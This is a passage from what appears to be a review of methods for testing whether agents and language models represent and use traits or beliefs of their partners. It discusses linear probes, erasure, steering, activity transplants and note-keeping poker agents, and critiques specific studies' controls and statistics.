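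The single-partner agents were never rewarded for telling partners apart, yet a probe could read partners' speeds from their memories to some extent. Presumably a partner's speed affects what an agent sees, which its memory then reflects. Only the full version's advantage over these agents is therefore evidence of what training with varied partners added. An untrained network would have provided a similar baseline. The study's baseline was a probe trained on random vectors, which contain no information, so it marks the level of chance and rules out none of the explanations in the table of controls.

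Another problem is that every partner in the probe's test data had also appeared in its training data. For each type of agent and each layout, the researchers recorded 46 partners in 20 episodes with different random seeds, then trained the probe on 16 of the seeds and tested it on the other four. The waiting times used to test the ego agent allow only 25 pairs, so the 46 partners must include others, perhaps from the ego agent's own training.

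A linear probe can memorise labels for 46 partners if each partner's episodes form a tight cluster in a memory of 128 numbers. There are then fewer cluster centres than dimensions, so unless the centres line up in some special way, the probe can fit any assignment of labels to them, including a random one. It could therefore guess a trait accurately for familiar partners even if the memory only tells the partners apart without representing the trait.

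This objection is limited because the partners differed only in their two waiting times. They all used the same pair of networks for the two jobs, so the ego agent could tell them apart only by the effects of their speed. The names would therefore have to come from speed in some form. We still don't know whether the memory has a common code for speed, in which a partner with waiting times of 4 and 7 shares one feature with every other partner whose first time is 4, and another with every other partner whose second time is 7. The researchers could find out from their existing recordings by training the probe without that partner and then testing it on that partner.

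In the behavioural tests, the agents assigned jobs sensibly to partners whose speeds lay outside the training range, which memorising the training partners would not explain. They also reassigned the work when the partner changed. But to assign jobs sensibly, an agent mostly needs to know which job its partner does faster. For example, the same assignment is right whether the partner's waiting times are 0 and 10 or 1 and 9. The study therefore gives good evidence that the agents learned and used their partners' relative skill, but weaker evidence that they stored the two speeds separately, because only the probe supports that.

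### Identity, payoff and aggression in poker

Even when a memory clearly distinguishes partners, the training objective affects which of their properties a probe can read. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning records of poker games into embeddings of the players. The contrastive method trains the network to give two games by the same player against different opponents similar embeddings that differ from those of other players' games. Its loss has the same form as the one MIX uses to match embeddings with rewards. The hybrid method, which Grover and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the embedding both to distinguish players and to predict their actions.

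The players were neural networks with random weights, scaled to make their play diverse. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, and Leduc poker has six cards and two rounds. The researchers then tested whether linear classifiers could identify the player among 500 and how well linear predictors could estimate payoffs. "Error removed" is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting the average payoff.

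| Test | Contrastive, Kuhn | Hybrid, Kuhn | Contrastive, Leduc | Hybrid, Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player identified (chance 0.2%) | 47.9% | 25.7% | 57.8% | 38.9% |
| Error removed, payoff against a random opponent | 71.1% | 72.4% | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| Error removed, payoff between two given players | 47.2% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 18.7% |
| Aggression, in five levels (chance 20%) | 79.7% | 75.3% | 56.0% | 56.3% |

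The contrastive embeddings were much better for identity, and the hybrid ones were somewhat better for payoffs. Aggression was about equally readable from both, with differences small enough to fall within the variation between training runs. A probe for aggression would therefore have succeeded on either network without showing which objective the network was trained on or what else its embedding was good for.

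Aggression here means how often a player bets or raises. Wang and colleagues point out that in Kuhn poker this frequency nearly describes a player's whole behaviour. Aggression is a habit in the sense used here, because the players are networks with random weights and have no attitude to risk that could reappear in another game. The measurement does not support the stronger reading that the word "aggression" invites. To test that reading, a researcher would need players whose betting follows from a preference, and a second game in which the same preference leads to different moves.

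Recognising players also helped little in choosing how to play against them. Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to choose a counter-strategy from a library of 450 players for each of 50 new opponents. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, the best contrastive version earned 0.351 on average. Always choosing the library player with the best overall record earned 0.343, and choosing perfectly for each opponent would have earned 0.538. The embeddings therefore provided about 4% of the possible gain from knowing the opponent. In Leduc poker they provided about 1%, which could easily be chance. A probe, such as the classifier on MIX's embeddings, can therefore recognise opponents even when the embeddings barely improve play.

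### Recognising a policy in unfamiliar situations

A probe can also identify a partner from where it goes instead of how it decides. If d(s) is how often a partner finds itself in situation s, the record of its play contains each pair of situation and action with frequency

$$P(s,a)=d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

A difference in d, the distribution of situations reached, may be enough to tell two partners apart without looking at their policies, π. For instance, a beginner and an expert may reach very different situations.

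Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, tried to remove this shortcut by keeping the policies the same while changing the situations or actions in the test data. They compared several encoders that summarise a record of play with a method that searches for the embedding that best reproduces the observed choices when added to a shared network. This embedding therefore has to describe how actions depend on situations.

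One test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot controlled by policies of different skill. On the ordinary data, a linear probe identified the policy perfectly from the embeddings of all four main methods. On a harder set with about twenty times as much data, accuracy remained perfect for the new method but fell to 76%, 62% and 50% for the others. The method that scored 76% had the smallest error in predicting the robot's actions, 0.31 compared with 0.40 for the new method. One encoder can therefore predict actions better than another but be worse at distinguishing the policies behind them. The comparison used only two training runs.

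Results on human data were mixed. The new method was best at identifying Formula 1 drivers, with 19% accuracy against 15% for the next best, but it identified only 50% of chess players, while another method identified 70%. Kang and Narasimhan suggest that encoders based on past play do well where shortcuts are available, such as a chess player's repeated openings. That would explain the results, but researchers have no known policy for the human players to check it against. Where researchers control the partners, they can fit the probe on one set of situations and test it on another where the same partners act on the same traits. A probe that depends on where partners go should then lose accuracy.

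### Beliefs in language models

Language models are a useful comparison because researchers can specify in a story exactly what a character has seen. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. In a typical story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor noticing. The model's input is the story followed by a statement about the milk. A linear probe then classifies the statement as true or false, either from Noor's point of view or from that of an observer who knows everything.

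The observer's view could be read with close to 100% accuracy from the early layers of most models, and accuracy reached 95% even in the smallest. Noor's view became readable only in the middle layers, where accuracy peaked at about 80% for Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters and 60% for Pythia with 12 billion. Further training on instructions or human feedback raised the accuracy for Noor's view by as much as 29 percentage points in the smaller models.

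The design makes the 80% more convincing than an ordinary probe score. If Noor misses the swap in half the stories, a probe that could read only what is really in the jug would be right about her belief half the time. To do better, the probe needs both what the statement claims and whether Noor noticed the swap, because "almond" is true for her if she noticed and "oat" if she didn't. The red coin example needs the same kind of combination, and a linear probe fails there if the memory only lists the two facts. The larger models had apparently combined the facts by the middle layers, where the probe was applied.

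The control task provides weaker evidence. Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels at random across examples and report that probes then scored at chance, which they interpret as evidence against spurious patterns. But no probe can predict unstructured labels for new examples, so this result was almost guaranteed. Hewitt and Liang avoided the problem by giving each word one random label wherever it appeared, so that a probe could memorise the labels. A closer equivalent here would give one random label to all the examples built from the same story. A second control was more informative. Bortoletto and colleagues reduced the activity to a much smaller number of its main dimensions, which left the probes far fewer weights for memorising, and the probes kept most of their accuracy.

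Small changes to the text also reduced accuracy on Noor's view, while accuracy on the observer's view stayed high. These changes included adding ten random tokens (words or word fragments) before the statement and adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story should have helped, but it generally reduced accuracy too. Either the models' representation of Noor's belief was fragile, or it moved to a part of the activity where the probe couldn't find it. Training a new probe on the altered text and comparing it with the old one can separate these possibilities. Bortoletto and colleagues also improved the models' answers by editing their activity, which provides evidence that a probe alone can't.

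### What a probe result permits

Suppose a probe can read a partner's caution from an ego agent's memory, even for partners left out of the probe's training. Suppose it also does so more accurately than probes on an untrained copy of the agent, on the agent's inputs and on its actions. The researcher can then say that training the agent made information about caution easy to read from its memory, for partners and situations like those tested. If the result holds when caution and slow movement no longer go together, the researcher can also rule out speed as the source. These results don't show that the policy uses the information, as the recurrent agent in Treasure Hunt illustrated.

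A failed probe supports weaker conclusions, because information can be present in a form that the probe can't extract. For example, Wang and colleagues described each Leduc player by its complete policy, a list of 2,808 numbers that exactly determines the player's average payoff against a random opponent. A linear predictor of that payoff removed only 22% of the error when given this list, less than when given either of the two learned embeddings of 128 numbers.

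A negative result is credible only if the researcher shows that the probe could have succeeded. One check is to apply the same procedure to the informed agent, which receives the partner's trait as an input. If the probe fails there too, even though that agent adapts to its partners, the problem is probably with the probe. Another check is to train a flexible model to predict the trait from the full history of play. If it can't, the games may not have revealed the trait. If both checks succeed but neither linear nor more powerful probes find the trait in the ego agent's memory, the most likely explanation is that the ego agent didn't keep it.

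## Changing the representation to see whether the agent uses it

To find out whether the policy relies on what a probe can read from the ego agent's memory, a researcher can change the memory and watch what the agent does.

### Why readable information can go unused

Suppose a policy is a single layer with weights W that turns a memory h of 128 numbers into scores for seven actions. If something moves the memory by an amount c along a direction v, the scores become

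$$W(h+c\,v)=Wh+c\,Wv$$

If Wv = 0, the move doesn't affect the action. With only seven scores, at least 121 independent directions have this property, and a probe can read all of them. In a recurrent agent, such a direction may still affect later actions, because each memory helps to produce the next one. It has no effect only if its contents never reach a part of the memory that the policy reads.

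Training does little to remove information that the policy doesn't use, and it may even store that information for another purpose. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained their kitchen agents with Proximal Policy Optimisation, which also teaches the network to estimate future reward. A faster partner means more soup, so if the policy and the reward estimate draw on the same memory, that memory could store the partner's speed because it improves the estimate, even if the policy ignores it. An intervention therefore has to change the agent's actions, not just its reward estimate, to show that the policy uses the trait.

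Large language models can also carry information that they don't use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues on a model that makes moral judgements. A linear probe could detect a text's moral framing, but the direction that encoded the framing was almost at right angles to the one that determined the verdict, and the framing had no measurable effect on verdicts.

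### Erasing, pushing and copying

Erasure removes a trait from the memory and leaves the rest. For a trait with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the trait and scale its weights to length 1. This gives the direction v.
2. While the agent plays, replace its memory at every step with h′ = h − [(h − m)·v] v, where m is the average memory. All partners now look average along v.
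3. Train a new probe on the edited memories. If it can still read the trait, remove its direction too, and repeat until new probes do no better than chance.
4. Compare the agent's play with its play after the same number of random directions have gone.

The erasure has to be repeated at every step because a recurrent agent can otherwise rebuild the trait from its next few observations. If the kitchen agent relies on its partner's relative speed, it should now assign jobs as if every partner were equally good at both, but still find its way to the stove. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, a 2021 method of this kind, amnesic probing, showed that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read from it. If erasure has no effect, the policy may still be using a copy of the trait in a form that the linear probes missed.

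Steering pushes the memory along the direction by a chosen amount:

$$h'=h+c\,\sigma\,v$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of memories along v, so c = 1 is an ordinary difference between partners and c = 10 is far outside anything the agent has experienced. Trying several values of c, including negative ones, shows whether behaviour changes gradually.

A transplant copies the memory formed with partner A into an episode with partner B. The researcher can copy all of it, or only the part along v:

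$$h'=h_B+\big[(h_A-h_B)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Mon-Williams and colleagues proposed a version of this as future work. They would start an agent with the final memory from an earlier episode with the same partner, and see whether it adapts faster than an agent that starts without one. Faster adaptation would show that the memory holds something reusable about the partner or the kitchen. Giving the agent the memory of a different partner would be more revealing, because the agent should then make specific mistakes. If the memory is of partner A, who was quick at serving, and the new partner B is quick at preparing, the agent should first tell B to serve, then correct itself as evidence comes in.

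A memory also records the state of the kitchen, such as which pots are full. Researchers therefore need a second transplant for comparison, from an episode with a different partner that has the same speeds as B. Any disruption from this second transplant comes from the recorded kitchen state or the transplant itself.

### What a faithful feature predicts

If a feature tracks a trait and the policy uses it, changing the feature should shift behaviour in the direction the trait implies, by an amount that grows with the size of the change, and only where the trait matters, without harming unrelated skills. These predictions can be made exact in the earlier example, where the ego agent buys a gamble that pays 100 or nothing from a partner who values money by raising it to a power. For comparison, the partner now also sells a voucher worth 30 for certain, whose price doesn't depend on the partner's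 attitude to risk.

| Power to which the steered feature corresponds | Offer for the gamble | Offer for the voucher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cautious) | 25 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 34.4 | 30 |
| 0.8 (bolder) | 42 | 30 |

If both offers rise together, the direction probably controls how generous the ego agent is. If only offers for the gamble rise, as in the table, the direction could still control the ego agent's own attitude to risk. To rule this out, the researcher can give the ego agent a gamble of its own to keep or exchange. Changing a feature about the partner should not affect that choice.

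A successful intervention often lowers the agent's reward. If the real partner would accept 25 and steering makes the agent offer 42, the agent gives up 17 more than it needed to. We would expect this loss from an agent that is mistaken about its partner, and it meets the condition that a representation can be wrong. But a fall in reward alone proves little, since almost any damage to the agent's memory would cause one.

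### Shifting beliefs in language models

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports an early test of this kind on two small language models. The study used stories like that of Noor, the barista whose oat milk a colleague swaps for almond milk, and probed the models' attention heads, the components that move information between words. In Mistral-7B, many heads revealed whether a statement was actually true, the best with 98% accuracy. Most revealed nothing about whether Noor would believe it, and the best reached 78%. A third kind of probe judged both at once, choosing among the four possible combinations, and was right 79% of the time, against 25% by chance.

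The researchers then steered the most informative heads while the model answered two-option questions. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy when the character noticed the change and when the character didn't, along with the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

| Direction of the push | Noticed | Did not notice | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
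| "True for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| "False in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "True for the character, false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The last direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs, while random directions had no effect. The effect generally grew with the strength of the push. General skills didn't suffer. Mistral-7B scored 57.7% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57.5% before. The direction found with one kind of question also helped with others. In another set of stories, written to a different template, it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 63.8% to 71.0%.

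If steering makes the model treat characters as unaware, it should get some stories wrong in which they did notice, so the drop from 95% to 85% in the first column doesn't count against the causal claim. But the drop does make it less convincing that steering improved the model's reasoning. Before steering, the model gave the answer that matched reality in 95% of stories where the character noticed and 67% of those where the character didn't. After steering, it did so in 85% and 34%, if we count every wrong answer as a choice of the other option. A simple bias against whatever is currently true would lower both figures. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, a bias strong enough to lower 67% to 34% would lower 95% to about 79%. The observed 85% is somewhat better than that, but with about 100 stories of each kind, the difference could be chance.

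DeepSeek-7B, the other model, shows the same trade-off more clearly. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, and the share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. To test whether steering changes how the model represents Noor's belief or only biases it against the current state, one could steer the model and ask what is in the jug now. The answer should stay "almond milk" in the first case but would change in the second.

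In the third row of the table, a probe could find "true for the character", but pushing along it had no effect. This may not be another case of readable but unused information. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about reality overpowered the push. Or the push may have had no clear meaning, because each question offers two statements and "this is true for Noor" doesn't favour either. A null result is informative only if the researcher can predict which way the behaviour should move.

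In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a task closer to partner modelling. They showed models two agents moving between three rooms in a grid, where a closed door hides what happens behind it. They also found heads from which a probe could read an agent's belief, and report that steering these heads significantly improved the models' answers.

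### Looking up what a character believes

Steering shows that a direction affects the answer but not how the model arrives at it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B with transplants between stories. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers propose that it does so as follows:

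1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Where the story mentions a drink, it stores the marks of the character and the container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their marks direct the model's attention to the drink with matching marks. It retrieves that drink's own mark, "second drink".
4. This mark directs its attention back to the second drink, and it retrieves the word "coffee".

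They call each retrieval a lookback. To test the last two steps, they ran the model on another story, in which Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The correct answer for this story is "tea", the first drink. They copied the model's activity at the last position before the answer from this run into the run on the original story, one layer at a time. When they copied it from layers after 56, the model answered "tea", so the activity already held the word. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original story and doesn't occur in the new one. The proposed mechanism predicts this, because the model has only "first drink" at that stage, and the first drink in the original story is beer.

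This is stronger evidence than a change from one answer to its opposite, because carrying over the other story's answer could never produce "beer". But beer is the only other drink in the original story, so a disturbance that suppressed "coffee" might sometimes produce "beer" by default. That explanation is unlikely because the effect was consistent over 80 cases and confined to a range of layers. Stories with three drinks would test it properly.

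A second experiment added a sentence about whether one character could see the other. The researchers copied activity from a story where Bob could see Carla into one where he couldn't, to see whether the answer would change from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activity at the added sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying it at the question and answer did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they copied both. A lookback explains this gap because it needs a matching pair of marks, and changing only one breaks the match.

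All 80 cases were ones the model answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but not why it fails. It seldom failed on these simple stories. In the earlier preprint, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues report 95.7% accuracy without the sentence about who sees whom and 99% with it. When nobody sees anybody else, what Carla believes is also what she poured, so the first two lookbacks would work just as well for a question about her actions. The experiment on who can see whom is more specific to belief.

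The result also affects when to intervene. The model doesn't need a running summary of Carla, because it can look back at the story once it has the question. An ego agent that can attend to its whole history might likewise infer a partner's caution only when it has to make an offer. Erasing caution from its activity earlier in the episode would then have no effect, even though the agent uses the trait. For such an agent, the intervention has to cover the moment when it chooses its offer.

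### Training a model to carry beliefs

"Steering" sometimes means something quite different. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) uses two copies of a language model and dialogues in which people negotiate over food, water and firewood. The first copy reads the dialogue. The second copy receives the activity from one of the first copy's layers and answers questions about what each person wants, believes and intends. *CoSToM* then trains small add-on weights in the first copy's early layers until the second copy's answers improve. After that, the second copy uses the activity from the trained first copy to write the next line of the negotiation.

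Judges rated how well the replies took account of the other person's state of mind on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B, training raised the average rating from 0.081 to 0.499 with a language-model judge and from 0.165 to 0.485 with human judges. When add-ons were also trained in all layers of the second copy, the average from the same language-model judge was only 0.245.

But this shows only that a model writes better replies after being trained to encode the speakers' wishes and beliefs. It doesn't test whether the original model used the information it already had about them, because the training changed that information. An ego agent trained this way to model its partners accurately might also play better, whether or not it used its partner model before.

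The same doubt applies to the claim that these models encode mental states mainly in their early layers. Before training, the second copy of Llama-3-8B identified the first speaker's wishes in 37% of cases from layer 0, 41% from layer 2 and 2% from layer 24. The base model scored 40%. Activity at layer 0 is still close to the words of the dialogue, so the second copy, as a complete language model, can infer the wishes itself, which is again the problem of the over-powerful probe. The low score at layer 24 may mean only that the second copy can't decode activity from so late a layer.

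### Dormant pathways

Even with an unchanged network, an intervention can create the effect that it seems to reveal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a researcher copies activity along a single direction. The direction can combine two unrelated ones:

$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(v_{\text{disconnected}}+v_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

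The disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but normally stays the same for both inputs.

Suppose that an ego agent's memory consists of two numbers. The first is +1 with a cautious partner and −1 with a bold one, but the policy never reads it. The second is always 0, and the policy would lower its offers if it rose. The memories are (1, 0) for the cautious partner and (−1, 0) for the bold one. Copying the cautious memory into the bold episode along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

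$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the agent lowers its offers as if it thought its partner was cautious, but it would never do this in normal play. Copying the whole memory instead gives (1, 0), and the offers stay the same.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model that chooses which of two names correctly completes a sentence. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, copying activity along it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer's activity didn't reduce the preference. They also report a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can be evidence of real causal structure in the network. That may be right about what the network could do, but for an ego agent the question is usually what it does with its partners, and a pathway that is never active during play is irrelevant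 to that.

Tanyel and Ayvaz developed the practical check of comparing with the whole memory into a general one. They prove that when the memory is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying everything, provided the changes are small. In the example, copying along (1, −1)/√2 would give (0, −1) and raise the offers by as much as copying along the other direction lowered them, so the total is zero. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the combined effect of the other parts must be in the opposite direction.

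This often happens with directions that an algorithm chose for their effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied distributed alignment search, a common method for finding such directions, using sentences that express a feeling. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a scale where 1 is the effect of replacing the entire input with one that calls for the opposite answer.

| Where the researchers copied activity | Whole activity | Learned direction |
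|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Last state before the answer | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very" in another sentence, layer 12 | About 0 | 0.49 |

Training the direction instead to match the effect of copying all the activity at the same place removed most of the excess. Subtracting the average activity for one class of input from the average for the other gives a direction without any search, and on most tasks its effect was also close to that of copying all the activity. For a partner's caution, the researcher can therefore subtract the average memory with bold partners from the average with cautious ones, and fix this direction before looking at behaviour.

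A misleading direction can have as large an effect as the whole activity, so a match in size is not proof. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this happens in one of Makelov and colleagues' toy examples. It also helps to check that the part of the direction the policy reads differs between cautious and bold partners in normal play, which it doesn't in the two-number memory. The numbers in the table come from copying rather than pushing, so we can't draw firm conclusions from them about results like Zhu and colleagues'.

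Recurrent agents allow a cleaner comparison than language models because everything they carry from one step to the next is in their memory. If a researcher copies the whole memory from one moment to another at which the kitchen looks the same, the agent will act exactly as it would have with the first moment's history. The researcher can then compare the effect of changing any single direction in the memory with the effect of replacing all of it.

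### Mappings that can fit anything

Dormant pathways are a problem for tests of a single direction. A broader objection applies to claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "estimate the partner's caution, then set the offer". To test such a claim, researchers map each variable of the algorithm to some part of the network's activity. They then change the variable and the corresponding activity together, and check that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can take any form. With no limit on the mapping, passing the test is therefore not evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

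A flexible mapping can make an agent appear to use a trait that it doesn't represent. Suppose an ego agent has memorized a good offer for each of twenty partners, and its memory records only which partner it faces. The mapping can contain a table of the partners' attitudes to risk. When the researcher sets the variable "caution" to high, the mapping looks up a cautious partner and replaces the agent's memory of its current partner with the memory for that partner. The agent's offer falls, as the algorithm predicts, but only the mapping contained the information about who is cautious.

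Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues accept that this rules out the trivial result, but point out that it assumes networks store information linearly. If a network stores a trait in some other way, a linear mapping will miss it. Once researchers allow more complex mappings, they have no principled way to balance complexity against fit. A linear restriction isn't a complete safeguard either, since every learned direction in the table above was linear.

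Two of the controls for probes also work for mappings of any form. The first is to test the mapping on partners that weren't used to fit it, because a mapping that is only a table of known partners would fail. The second is to fit the mapping again with a random level of caution assigned to each partner. If it fits equally well, its success with the real levels proves little.

Copying whole memories needs no mapping. Prakash and colleagues' main results don't depend on one, because copying the model's full activity at a position gave "beer" and "tea" at the same layers as copying the smaller parts they had searched for. But a whole memory contains everything the agent has noticed, so a change in the agent's offers could come from the partner's walking speed as easily as from the partner's caution. A researcher who builds the partners can solve this by choosing two that differ only in their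 attitude to risk, keeping both out of training, and swapping the agent's memories of them.

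## Checking what language models say about their opponents

A language model that plays a game can describe its opponent in writing, either in notes kept between rounds or in the reasoning it produces before a move. Researchers can read this description without a probe and change it by editing the text. But the description can be false, and even a true one may not influence play, so it needs the same kinds of checks as a feature inside a network.

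### Three checks for a written label

Suppose a poker agent notes that an opponent is "aggressive". This implies that the opponent raises more often than other players, which the record of play can confirm or refute. Only hands played after the agent wrote the note should count, because the note may just describe the hands that prompted it. If s is +1 for a label that implies more raising and −1 for one that implies less, the label has the right direction when

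$$s\,(r_{\text{opponent}}-r_{\text{others}})>0$$

where r is how often a player raises in the later hands. A true label can still fail by chance. If the opponent raises on 30% of hands in the long run and the others on 25%, the opponent will come out above 25% in only about 84% of 100-hand sessions.

Another check is whether the agent's play fits the label. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives a strict rule for this. An action a is consistent with a stated belief b if

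$$a\in BR(b)$$

where BR(b) is the set of actions that would pay most if b were true. The rule is informative only if rival beliefs call for different actions. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting pays most whatever the other player does, so a player that defects is consistent with every belief.

A label can be true and fit the agent's play without having caused that play, because both may come from the same history of hands. To test whether the label affects play, the researcher can swap the notes on two opponents, or replace "folds under pressure" with "never folds", and change nothing else. An agent that relies on its notes should then bluff against the wrong player. As a control, the researcher can reword a note without changing its meaning, which should not change how the agent plays.

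### Poker players with notebooks

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of Texas Hold'em per session. In ten of the 20 sessions, the agents could keep a file of notes between hands. They usually began with labels such as "aggressive player" and later predicted what an opponent would do in a given situation. One agent noted that "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", then raised three times with a weak hand until its opponent folded.

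Lin and Hou used a language model to grade the notes for theory of mind on a scale from 0 to 5. Sessions with memory averaged at or just below level 3, and sessions without memory stayed at 0. The zeros were almost guaranteed, because the grades came from the notes and the agents without memory had instructions not to create files. The grades also depend on a note's form rather than its truth, so a prediction like "when he checks, he is weak" earns level 3 even if it is wrong.

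Three other results bear more directly on whether the notes were true and whether they mattered.

| Question | Result | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Did play against an opponent change after the first label? | Average shift of 0.51, against 0.27 in memoryless controls | p = 0.26 |
| Did the label have the right direction? | Yes for 55.4% of 56 labels | p = 0.50 |
| Did stronger labels go with larger deviations from the table average? | Rank correlation of 0.36 | p = 0.005 |

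The shift combines changes in how often the agent raised, how much it bet and how often it folded to a raise, across 43 agent-opponent pairs. Lin and Hou also report a large standardised effect of 1.20, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.58, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value of 0.26.

Another weakness of the comparison is that agents typically wrote their first labels within seven hands, while the controls used arbitrary split points. A player that raises on 25% of hands throughout will, by chance alone, show a difference of about 16 percentage points between its first 5 hands and the other 95. Splitting the same session in the middle gives an expected difference of only 7 points. Unless the control splits came equally early, the difference in timing could explain the whole gap between 0.27 and 0.51. Splitting the memoryless sessions at the same hand numbers would solve the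 problem.

With 31 of 56 labels right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 42% to 68%. The correlation of 0.36 doesn't contradict this, because it measures only the size of an opponent's deviation and ignores its direction. Calling an extremely passive player "extremely aggressive" would even strengthen the correlation. The agents therefore seem to have noticed which opponents played unusually, but there is no good evidence that they knew how those opponents differed.

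That combination would be strange, but the choice of players may explain it. All three were copies of one model, so most of them were probably close to average, and for such players the accuracy of a label's direction is close to chance. A few emphatic labels about unusual players could still have been right. If so, accuracy should rise with the strength of the label, which Lin and Hou could check with the same 56 labels.

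The agents with notes also followed a cautious standard strategy less often, in 67% of their opening decisions compared with 79% for agents with the same strategy advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret this as the agents deliberately exploiting particular opponents. Keeping notes may well have changed how the agents played, but nobody edited or swapped the notes, so we don't know whether their content mattered.

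### Notes trained to win the next game

Lin and Hou's agents wrote whatever notes they liked. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, trained a language model called MemoPilot to write notes that help another model win. After each game, MemoPilot writes an analysis, a list of hypotheses about the opponent, and advice for the next game. The player is a separate model whose weights never change, and it sees only the advice. For training, the researchers run 16 parallel series of games against the same opponent and give the notes that follow game t in series i the credit

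$$A_{i,t}=r_{i,t+1}-\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}r_{j,t+1}$$

where r is the score in the next game. Notes gain credit if that game goes better than in the average series. A true hypothesis earns nothing unless it leads to better advice.

The table gives average scores over five games. In rock-paper-scissors, a game has six rounds and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost. In poker, the score is chips won over two hands, and the players swap cards and seats for the second hand.

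| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Advice from the same model before training | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| True description of the opponent's strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| Counter-strategy by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| MemoPilot's advice | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The true description helped much less than MemoPilot's advice, presumably because the player couldn't work out how to respond to it. An informed agent's score is therefore a poor upper bound when the agent can't use the information. Cai and colleagues also had another model reword the advice without changing its content. The scores fell only to 3.12 and 1.65, so most of the benefit came from the content.

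To see whether the notes were specific to an opponent, Cai and colleagues had the player face opponent A for five games and then opponent B for five more, while MemoPilot kept updating the same notes.

| Before the five games against B | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier games | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five games against A | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five games against B | 5.22 | 3.58 |

The last two rows differ only in whom the notes were about. Compared with notes on the wrong opponent, notes on the right one added 2.66 points per game in rock-paper-scissors, a large difference when the maximum score is 6, but only 0.32 chips in poker. The first row includes an opening game without notes. If that game went like the average game without notes, the other four games averaged about 4.0 in rock-paper-scissors and 2.9 in poker. Notes on the wrong opponent therefore did harm in rock-paper-scissors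 but not in poker.

Cai and colleagues take the poker result as a sign that MemoPilot can revise its beliefs. It could also mean that the poker advice suits most of the opponents in the test, which had only nine. The score from the first game after the switch would help to decide between these explanations, because MemoPilot has not yet seen the new opponent at that point. The poker score was 1.21 when opponents changed every two games and 1.25 against an opponent with its own memory. Both are below 2.03 but far above the −1.36 without notes.

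One published example shows why the hypotheses need checking even when the advice works. After four hands, MemoPilot marked as "Confirmed" that the opponent raised too much, especially after the player checked. The only evidence it cited was a raise after the player had called. It advised the player to raise more and never fold to a raise, and the player won 32 chips in the next game. To find out whether the hypotheses matter, a researcher can edit the list and see whether MemoPilot's next advice changes to match. Watching only the player isn't enough, because the player never sees the hypotheses.

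### Vectors in place of words

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, argue that words are a poor medium for an agent model because a sentence tends to commit the agent to one guess about its partner. Their method, ToM2Vec, uses ten learned vectors instead. It trains Qwen3-8B, a small language model, with a copy of itself as the partner:

1. The partner writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
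2. The method records the partner's internal activity at ten points in this text.
3. The ego agent, which sees only its own side of the game, produces ten vectors, and training turns them towards the partner's.

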